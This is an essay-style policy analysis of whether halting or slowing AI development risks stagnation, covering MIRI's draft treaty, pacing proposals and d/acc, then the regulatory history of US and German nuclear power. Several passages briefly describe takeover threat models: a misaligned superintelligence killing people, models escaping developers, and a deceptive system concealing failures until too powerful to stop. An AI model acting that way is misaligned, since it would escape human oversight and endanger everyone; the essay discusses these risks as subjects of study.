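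A good reply to MacAskill is that a society that stops inventing also stops inventing new dangers. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", meaning instructions simple and cheap enough to let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover some eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen much sooner. A civilisation that levelled off just before such a discovery might be safer than one that carried on.

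Nielsen adds that without the prospect of superintelligence he would probably leave the worry to future generations, because people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems science has created so far. This is nearly the reverse of the argument that civilisation needs AI. In his view, people can handle their problems fairly well for now, and AI is the reason those problems may soon become more than they can handle.

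The case for moving beyond the present level of technology is stronger if the world lacks defences. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh suggested that modern economies may be systematically better at producing dangerous capabilities than at building the safeguards to control them. If so, a plateau now would leave the world short of safeguards. But more progress of the usual kind would widen the shortfall, so the world would need progress that favours defence. The order of inventions matters too. Nielsen's example is whether an effective missile shield comes before or after many countries have intercontinental missiles.

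Premise 3 therefore holds for only some plateaus. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), for example, models whether passing through a dangerous stage faster lowers the total risk. The historical evidence is thinner, and Tainter's cases are not evidence about human extinction. They show societies that grew fragile and lost their complexity, a loss he argues may have benefited much of the population. He also thinks a state can collapse only where no strong competitor is ready to absorb it, so a cluster of rival states must collapse together or not at all.

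### What AI tools could do about it

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) is the most concrete attempt to say how AI could help. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants people to speed up particular applications instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Its main examples are these:

| Purpose | Tool | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
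| Understanding | Forecasting | Predict new technologies and their strategic effects early enough for people to prepare |
| Understanding | Fact-checking | Help people judge which claims and which other AI systems they can trust |
| Understanding | Philosophy | Help people reflect on moral questions and avoid subtle but catastrophic mistakes |
| Coordination | Negotiation | Search for agreements that suit all parties and keep their private information confidential |
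| Coordination | Treaty verification | Monitor compliance, or serve as an arms inspector that won't leak secrets |
| Coordination | Structured transparency | Check that nobody is building extremely destructive weapons, with less intrusion than ordinary surveillance |
| Specific dangers | Automated AI safety research | Help safety methods keep pace with more complex AI systems |
| Specific dangers | Information security | Make it harder for people to steal powerful models, or for the models to escape |
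| Specific dangers | Pathogen monitoring | Stop people from synthesising pandemic viruses, and detect outbreaks early |

Several of these would address long-standing problems for governments. Two countries may both want an arms agreement but fail to reach one because neither can check that the other is complying. An inspector that reports violations and nothing else could make a deal possible. Early warning of an outbreak is valuable even if no one ever builds a superintelligence.

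But Forethought starts from the view that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk today, and much of its list is for managing AI. People need automated safety research because AI systems are getting harder to control, and a main use of better negotiation would be to help laboratories and countries stop racing. A world that had successfully stopped AI would need these tools less, so it would be double counting to treat all their benefits as losses from a ban.

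Forethought also sees dangers in the tools. A small group could use better coordination to seize power and keep it. Tools that let people make binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats. They could also let humanity lock in a choice before it was wise enough to choose well.

The computer scientist Salem Lahlou thinks AI is already adding to the problem it is supposed to solve (*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, 2025). Synthetic media and algorithms designed to capture attention give people more to sort through, and opaque systems give regulators more to audit. Overloaded institutions then govern AI badly, which overloads them further. In Homer-Dixon's terms, AI would increase both the need for ingenuity and the supply of it.

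Lahlou also worries that people who hand their critical thinking to AI will get out of the habit of doing it themselves. The fear is reasonable, but he hasn't shown how large the effect is. He cites mostly older work on the internet and social media, along with recent commentary, and does not measure the effect himself. He accepts that AI could also reduce overload, by filtering and summarising information or helping large groups find agreement, if its designers put that ahead of profit.

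More intelligence may also achieve less than enthusiasts expect, because some of the observations science needs take a long time to make. Nielsen considers this a substantive objection to the idea that superintelligence would dramatically speed up science. He still expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks, and new ones to then appear. A clinical trial that has to follow patients for ten years would still take ten years, but better choices about which drugs to test could avoid a lot of waste.

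### What a freeze at today's level would lose

A ban on more capable models would leave people with the ones they already have. By the end of 2026, AI models could solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A society that froze AI at this level would have far better cognitive tools than one that had frozen it in 2022.

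Those tools could also go on improving for years. Forethought lists ways to improve an application that don't require a more capable underlying model. Developers can collect specialised data, write better tests, build software around a model that helps it with particular tasks, and make it easier to use. Institutions can learn to trust it. A health ministry that has barely begun to use AI for spotting outbreaks would have plenty to gain from existing models. (A strict freeze might forbid some of this, since fine-tuning a model on new data is a form of training.)

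The growth model of Bloom and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If wide use of existing AI models raised effective research effort tenfold and then stopped adding to it, productivity would eventually be about twice what it would otherwise have been. That is equivalent to some 43 years of growth at the usual rate. Afterwards, growth would again depend on how fast the rest of research effort was increasing. This is a large one-off gain, but 43 years is short compared with the centuries of stagnation that worry MacAskill.

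The gain might not be one-off, however. If chips kept getting cheaper, people could run more copies of the same models, or let each one work longer on a problem, and research effort could keep growing under the freeze. This would work as long as today's models could help with the remaining problems. After that, progress would depend increasingly on the work those models do badly, which people would have to do themselves.

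The certain loss from a freeze would be the chance to build systems that can do things existing ones can't. Some of the tools Forethought hopes for, such as trustworthy help with philosophy or with a fast-moving international crisis, may well need such systems. It is hard to say how much this loss matters, because nobody can list in advance the discoveries that a more capable system would have made.

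On the other hand, a freeze that everyone obeyed would remove most of the urgency from Forethought's case. Forethought argues that speeding up a protective tool by a few months could be crucial, because AI capabilities are changing so quickly that the tool might otherwise arrive after the danger it was meant to prevent. Under such a freeze, a defence that took five extra years would still face roughly the same AI systems. But if some people broke the freeze, defenders who obeyed the law could be using old models against attackers with new ones. For anyone guarding a hospital network, that would be worse than no freeze.

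### Substitutes for advanced AI

Ordinary specialised software could do part of the work. A program that screens orders for synthetic DNA doesn't need to write essays or plan a business, so a government could forbid general systems of superhuman ability and still improve its biosecurity. Narrow tools look less promising for negotiation, for forecasting the strategic effects of a new technology, or for moral philosophy, because these draw on knowledge of almost everything. Forethought expects broad progress in AI to drive many of the applications it wants. A ban on only the general systems would therefore preserve much of AI's help with well-defined dangers, but less of its help with judgement.

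Homer-Dixon's work suggests better institutions as a substitute for AI. Many of the failures he describes come from lobbying and badly designed markets, and people could fix some of these with knowledge they already have. Tainter's account of Europe offers some encouragement. European states could not collapse into simpler societies, because their neighbours would have absorbed them, and he suggests that discontented classes therefore pressed for a larger share in decisions. Competition between states and unrest within them may thus have helped to produce participatory government, which took considerable social ingenuity.

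Tainter's theory also gives a reason for caution about new institutions, because they add complexity. Each new agency, treaty and inspection scheme needs staff and money, and by his account later ones tend to achieve less than earlier ones. Reforms that removed or simplified rules would avoid this, but they are probably harder to organise.

Societies could also reduce their need for ingenuity by wanting less. Homer-Dixon told *READ* magazine that people's idea of the good life, with its large cars, large houses and distant holidays, is one of the things increasing the demand for solutions. But living more modestly would do little to reduce the danger from engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons.

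The most ambitious substitute for AI is to make people cleverer. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, propose human cognitive enhancement so that more capable people could solve problems that today's researchers can't. elifland thinks human cloning and genetic enhancement are already feasible or close to it, and that taboos are the main obstacle. If stagnation began to look likely, at least some countries would have strong reasons to experiment, because success might make them world powers.

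Genetic enhancement would be slow, though. A child whose parents selected or edited its genes would need twenty years or more to become a researcher, and a whole generation of such researchers would take longer. That may be acceptable if AI is halted for fifty years, but enhancement would be little help with a pandemic in the next ten. A public frightened enough to forbid advanced AI might well forbid enhancement too, and many countries already ban human cloning and germline editing.

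Enhancement would not necessarily be safer either. Nielsen warns that technologies for augmenting intelligence might help against a rogue superintelligence but could create new risks of misuse, because he worries about how much power a technology gives to whoever controls it. A brilliant person can design a weapon as well as a vaccine. Still, enhanced people would probably think at roughly human speed, and nobody could copy them by the million overnight, so a society would have more time to notice what was going wrong.

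Nobody has shown that any of these substitutes could do everything advanced AI might do. But nobody has shown that all of them together, along with the AI that already exists, would fall short, which is what the argument for needing advanced AI requires. That argument is most plausible for the first few decades of a halt, when enhanced researchers would still be children and institutions would have had little time to change. It is weaker for a halt lasting centuries, because people would have longer to find another way, provided they survived and didn't come to fear the alternatives as well.

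## The case for slowing AI, and for selective rules

Many of the people who want to halt AI also think that never building it would be a disaster. MIRI (2024), the institute where Bensinger works, states in its communications strategy that it aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a footnote, it adds that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that it wants humanity to build them once we know how to do so safely.

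Bostrom also read Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares, its president, as objecting to rushed development rather than to superintelligence itself, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports that reading. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* quotes a footnote in which they write that life from Earth, superhuman AI included, should eventually "go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". They object only to a rush that kills everyone first. Truthdig's hostile *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* criticizes them for wanting superintelligence as soon as somebody can control it.

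So they agree with Bostrom that a permanent halt would be terrible, and a fair test of their proposals is whether the halt they want could end.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop

Their argument starts from how developers make AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that training begins with billions of random numbers, which an automated process adjusts slightly, billions of times over, until the model's outputs are good. The resulting system works, but its developers don't know how. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares discusses why such systems are "grown not crafted".

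If nobody designs a model's goals, it is hard to be sure what they are. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different goals could lead a model to behave well during testing. A superintelligence whose goals left out human survival might kill everyone to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they could not learn from one that killed everyone.

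The book's title leaves out a condition. Yudkowsky and Soares mean superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. Better techniques and understanding could change their conclusion, so they can favour building superintelligence later.

Amodei has objected to this kind of reasoning because he thinks people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about it turn out to be wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that if Amodei has learned in the laboratory why these predictions are likely to fail, he should tell everyone else the reasons. That seems fair, but the same demand applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who are also predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has seen.

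### What the draft agreement forbids and permits

Four researchers at MIRI argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt to AI development (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition, because a halt in America alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

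The treaty would measure training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as many operations as this low ceiling would allow.

Nobody would be allowed to keep, outside a monitored facility, more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds they would need two years or more to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would not be much of a threat at first.

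The hidden cluster would become a threat if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two more years at that rate, the cluster could train an equally capable model in a few months. To keep the same protection for ten years, the coalition would have to lower its ceiling by a factor of about 60,000, to a level that a home computer could reach in days. Yudkowsky had already called for a falling ceiling in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023). Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of improvement.

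Scher and colleagues would rather not monitor home computers and doubt that anyone could, so they propose restricting the research that lowers the ceiling. The restriction would cover work on more capable general AI and work that could defeat the treaty's inspections, and might later extend to approaches other than deep learning. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They call the restriction regrettable and hope it would do negligible damage outside AI.

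People could go on using existing models, and the treaty would make explicit exceptions for safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars. This partly answers the worry that a ban on AI would stop most other progress too, though how well depends on how generously officials interpret the exceptions. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, is the sort of tool that supporters of a halt say they want to keep. Training it took slightly more than 10^24 operations, which is over the limit, so a model like it would need an exception.

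The permission to use existing models may already be out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained a system that could do much of the work of AI research, because after that the coalition would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had been driving much faster progress since about the summer. A treaty signed now might therefore have to restrict the existing models that would make a freeze bearable.

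### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, would need a track record of solving its problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse would also have to be in place, and a cautious project under international monitoring would develop the AI.

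These conditions are easier to meet than the proof of safety that Barnett worried about, since experts often agree that something works without being able to prove it. But if Bostrom is right that researchers learn most from the actual system, the treaty would forbid them to build what they most need to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for a similar reason. He writes that studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

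He thinks today's models are good enough to learn a great deal from. If so, studying them could keep alignment researchers busy through a halt of several years. In a longer halt, researchers would start to run out of things to learn from those models, and a cautious expert could still say that superintelligence was different, as Yudkowsky and Soares do now. The consensus would then have to come mostly from theory, and it's hard to guess how long that would take.

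The list of conditions could also grow. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before ending the treaty. They observe that people who aren't worried about misaligned AI might support a halt for these reasons. Their support would make the treaty easier to pass but harder to end, the problem Barnett described with broad coalitions.

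They also mention a less orderly ending. If leaders suspected that someone was secretly close to building superintelligence, they might have to choose between letting that project win and abandoning the treaty to build it themselves. The halt would then be temporary, but it would end in a race.

A sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it, would be a firmer promise than any of this because it puts the burden on those who want to keep the law. It still wouldn't guarantee that the law ends on time. The US Congress set the power to collect business records in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, but kept renewing it until it lapsed in 2020. MIRI's researchers could also reasonably object that the date would arrive whether or not anybody had learned to control a superintelligence.

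### Consensus and public consent

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, has support far beyond the circle around MIRI. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full one-sentence text. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it.

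The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a request for adequate safety measures. The organisers want companies to build controllable tools for health, energy and education in the meantime. They write that they oppose a *rush* to superintelligence in the preamble, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

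The Statement doesn't name anyone to decide whether its two conditions have been met or say how much agreement is enough, and in a dispute that vagueness favours keeping the prohibition. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that nobody could cleanly meet either condition, so the Statement amounts to a permanent ban. This goes too far, because governments regularly act on a scientific consensus that has a few dissenters, and a legislature could decide after an election or a referendum that the public had bought in.

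The signatories also don't all want the same outcome. Bengio talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue it. Some signatories might still object even if both conditions were met.

Under the second condition, a safe superintelligence would remain illegal for as long as the public disliked the idea, even if the reasons for the dislike no longer applied. The law would then enforce Bostrom's "permafrost". Campaigns for a slowdown also attract people with quite different concerns. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular YouTube creators, adopts the Statement's conditions. One of the creators says she signed to protect the environment, and another says she wants to fight misinformation, so progress in alignment wouldn't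 satisfy either of them.

Still, Häggström's reply to Bostrom gives a good reason to ask the public. Bostrom's 2026 paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing. He calculates that an early launch would often be best for people now alive. On some assumptions, he recommends an immediate launch even if the chance of killing everyone is 95 per cent.

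Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. It also measures people's interests mainly by how long and how well they would live, which may not be what they want. He guesses that hardly anybody, if asked, would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of a thousand years. He finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a prohibition, but he thinks requiring a solid majority of the world's population to agree is reasonable.

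Some of this criticism is unfair to Bostrom, who says he is leaving future generations for later work. He also doesn't quite advise "full speed ahead", since he recommends waiting near the end. Häggström is also only guessing about people's preferences. His point about consent is stronger, because a calculation of what is good for people doesn't give anyone the right to gamble with their lives.

Consent has one clear advantage over proof as a condition for ending a halt, because people can actually give it. But someone would have to organise the vote, and until then the halt would continue, even for people who are dying and would have taken the risk. Häggström's concern for future generations also counts both for and against a halt. They would lose everything in a catastrophe, but they would also lose the most from a halt that never ended.

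### Asking for brakes

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies made a more modest request. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They said their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

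The letter's signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on the letter's first day that it asked for the option to slow down or stop, but did not call for either yet. Some signatories would go further, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". MIRI made a similar request in 2024, urging governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch" in case they ever decided to use one.

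Having the option to slow AI down doesn't raise the problem of how to end a slowdown until somebody uses it, but the same tools would make a long ban practical. Inspectors who can verify for a year that every large computing centre has slowed down can do so for thirty years. Ilya Sutskever, another signatory, wrote that international pacing has to be done well because a bad implementation could make things worse. That is a reason to settle the rules for a slowdown before building the tools to enforce it, but the letter leaves those rules for later.

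*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of AI development over nine hours on 12 September 2026. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI added that pacing didn't mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should look after its own safety, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said no new laws were needed.

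Amodei's plan is the most detailed. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop that people may not be able to control.

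This plan is probably the best answer to the stagnation worry from anyone who wants to slow AI, because development never stops. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research. He also feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the plan led to stagnation, the most likely cause would be the evaluators, who have to confirm that a company has taken enough time to make its models safe. An evaluator who expected blame for every accident might never confirm it, which would turn the slowdown into a de facto ban. Competition with China makes that unlikely at present, and Amodei is firm that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

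People who are more worried about AI have the opposite complaint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but says that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, an extra year or two is not enough.

### A ban that is meant to last

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne think that humanity may need a permanent ban on research into advanced AI, and that AI accidents could be used to win support for it. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a University of Oslo paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would work. They argue that a small accident would look like a fixable fault, a very large one might come too late to help, and a deceptive system might cause none until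 it was too powerful to stop.

They would rely on unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly, labour movements across the world might demand that governments freeze it at a level where it couldn't threaten any more jobs. The change has to be fast, because people who lose their jobs gradually tend to blame themselves, and governments can placate them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, for now, people worried about AI safety might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious, that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, and that the plan might fail if the public heard about it.

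In a footnote, they take a position closer to MIRI's than their plan suggests. They use "ban" to include temporary moratoriums that give safety researchers more time, and they would much prefer reliable alignment to a blanket ban. But their plan gives the power to end the ban to people who want it for another reason. Their strategy is the takeover by workers that Barnett feared, and solving alignment would give the unions no reason to lift the ban.

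Sterri and Skjelbred see part of this problem. They write that alignment research might stall under such a ban, or that people might stigmatise or forbid it because it could lead back to systems that replace workers. They hope labour movements would learn to tell alignment research from research that makes AI more capable. If the movements didn't, the ban would also stop the work that was supposed to make it unnecessary. Of all these proposals, the ban is the most likely to produce permanent stagnation if it succeeds.

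### Speeding up protection instead

Differential technological development is meant as an alternative to speeding up or slowing down all technology. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. The aim is to influence the order in which inventions arrive. People may be unable to prevent engineered viruses forever, but they could try to have fast vaccines ready first.

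Most research would continue under this approach and some would go faster, so there is little risk of general stagnation. The hard part is deciding which technologies are protective, especially with AI. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI agents can now discover and exploit weaknesses in real software. The software's owner could use the same agents to find and repair those weaknesses. A rule that slowed the agents would also slow the repairs, so controlling who gets access first often makes more sense than holding the technology back.

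In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a programme he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to put more effort into technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He also wants those technologies to work without a central authority, because he fears that whoever controls AI in the name of safety could gain too much power.

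In January 2025 Buterin added that, if stricter liability for AI companies proved insufficient, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years in an emergency. In one version, large-scale AI hardware would contain a lock that let it run only if three international bodies signed a permission every week. Each signature would cover every machine or none, so nobody could exempt their own.

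The limit of one or two years directly addresses the worry about stagnation, but the weekly signature could prolong the restriction. A sunset clause ends a restriction unless officials agree to renew it, whereas Buterin's lock stops the machines unless all three bodies sign, so any one of them could keep the machines off by refusing. The time limit would need a separate means of enforcement, such as a lock that opened permanently after two years.

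Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. They say some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have better tools for a few dangerous years first. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but not against building defences during a slowdown. Cleaner air would be worth having under any of these proposals.

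In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much depends on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast and the effects to be transformative. But they think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will affect the timing more than capabilities will. They also point to a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They would put the effort into reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

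This approach doesn't stop AI, so nobody would have to lift a ban later. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a short pause would also do less harm than its critics fear, because hospitals and government offices would still be catching up with the models they already had. Their view is weakest for AI used inside the companies that build it, because a laboratory that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to reorganise. They take that possibility seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. If it did so quickly, gradual reform might come too late.

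Their argument also implies that a society could miss most of the benefits of AI without ever banning it. If institutions set the pace, frightened officials would only have to make each use slow to approve and risky to take responsibility for, much as Barnett thinks American regulators did with nuclear power.

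## Nuclear power: how far fear and rules held it back

American nuclear power, Barnett's example of a de facto ban, did stagnate, and its capacity has been close to 100 gigawatts since 1990. But utilities began giving up on new reactors several years before the accident usually blamed for the stagnation, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

### Orders dried up before the accident

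American utilities' orders for reactors peaked in 1973, at about 40. Demand for electricity had been growing by around 7 per cent a year, which doubles it every decade, and utilities assumed that this would continue. After the oil crisis that autumn, growth fell to less than half that rate. Utilities placed their last orders of the era in 1978 and eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered after 1973.

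Capacity took much longer to level off, because plants already under construction kept opening, and it roughly doubled between 1979 and 1990. Output rose by about another 40 per cent over the next twenty years, as operators learned to run the same reactors with fewer stoppages. The trouble therefore showed up in electricity statistics a decade or more late.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, gave no company permission to start building a power reactor between 1978 and 2012, but for most of that time no company applied. Companies began applying again in 2007, and the NRC went on to license 14 large reactors. Companies started building four of them and finished two, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. In the following years nobody started on the other ten licensed reactors, largely because shale gas had made electricity cheap.

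### Rules that changed during construction

The rules did much more damage in the 1970s and 1980s. A company then needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it. It often started building before the design was finished, and the regulator could demand changes during construction and after the plant opened. In 1975, for instance, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The NRC responded with stricter fire rules, and owners had to modify plants they had already designed or built.

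*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a government cost database that described in 1988 how new requirements disrupted construction. Designs kept changing to meet the requirements, so crews got in one another's way and had to redo finished work. Managers became preoccupied with inspections, and morale fell. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management and workflow. They lacked materials and tools, or found another trade's crew in their workspace.

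Delay also increased interest costs, at a time when American banks were charging their best customers as much as 20 per cent. If a company spreads its spending evenly over six years and borrows at 5 per cent, interest adds about 16 per cent to the cost of the plant. Doubling the construction time to twelve years raises that to 36 per cent, while keeping it at six years but borrowing at 12 per cent raises it to 43 per cent. With both changes, interest adds 113 per cent. About half of the rise from 16 to 113 per cent occurs only when the delay and the higher rate are combined, so the blame cannot be cleanly divided between regulators and banks.

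Fear kept at least one finished plant, Shoreham on Long Island, from ever operating commercially. The utility completed the reactor in the 1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion. But after Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans for the surrounding area, and the county refused to take part because it had decided that Long Island could not be evacuated safely. The state backed the county.

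In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of high-level waste. Half a century later, the country still has no permanent repository for it. This is the best American precedent for Barnett's worry about a pause with an end condition that nobody meets.

### How much of the decline regulation explains

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the construction costs of 107 American nuclear plants. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although engineers usually expect a design to get cheaper as companies repeat it. For three of the four main standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

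They then split the rise in costs for one common type of plant between 1976 and 1987 into 61 categories. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the rise. New rules increased the need for engineers and supervisors, but so did bad planning, so that figure isn't a measure of regulation.

To examine the causes of rising costs more closely, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, using design drawings and data on labour and materials. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, the part they can link most directly to regulation.

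The true share is probably higher. Westinghouse later redesigned the building so that natural air flow could cool it in an emergency, which required a much thicker steel shell. Eash-Gates and colleagues count this as research and development because safety was only one of its aims. But direct spending on the containment building was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the building may not be typical of the rest of the plant.

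Other countries also regulated reactors and had frightened citizens, so they are a useful comparison. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. It found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. It concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favours nuclear power.

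Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse the original study of using data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object to its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant were built in one night. This objection matters a lot here because delay, which adds interest, was one of the main ways that changing rules hurt American builders. Still, the American record looks bad even without interest, and including it would tend to make the record look worse.

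The comparison suggests that the way America regulated did more harm than the fact that it regulated. Builders can plan for a strict rule if they know about it before they pour the concrete. But the overruns continued after the United States moved to licensing a finished design in advance. At Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed. Even the libertarian Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* blames recent overruns in America and Europe on a mix of regulation, design choices and mismanagement.

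None of these studies estimates how much of the decline regulation caused. If the rest of the plant resembled the containment building, direct compliance would explain about 30% of the rise in construction costs, and indirect effects would add an unknown amount. Regulation can't explain why demand growth collapsed after 1973, and it explains little of the closures in the 2010s, when old plants were losing to cheap gas and wind. "De facto ban" is therefore a fair description of what happened in California or Long Island, but for the country as a whole it leaves out at least half of the explanation.

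### Germany decided to leave twice

Germany did ban nuclear power, and the process began long before the accident at Fukushima. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a phase-out with the utilities in 2000 and made it law in 2002. The law forbade new plants and capped how much more electricity each existing plant could produce, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. Two reactors had shut by 2005.

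In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's next coalition kept the plan but weakened it by extending the lives of the remaining 17 reactors by an average of twelve years. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down.

During those three months the government consulted the Reactor Safety Commission, which found that German plants were fairly robust, and an ethics commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Parliament sided with the ethics commission and voted at the end of June, by a huge majority, to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by fixed dates, the last by the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off much of the country's gas, the government let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023.

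The 2011 moratorium is weaker evidence than it first appears that temporary pauses become permanent by default. It restored an earlier ban, with almost the same final date, and it ended when legislators openly voted for something stricter. Fukushima mattered because Germany already had an anti-nuclear movement from the 1970s, a party that grew out of it, and a recent law to return to. For AI, the German case suggests watching for organisations that will still want a ban in thirty years, since a single frightening event may do little without them.

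### Deaths from closing reactors

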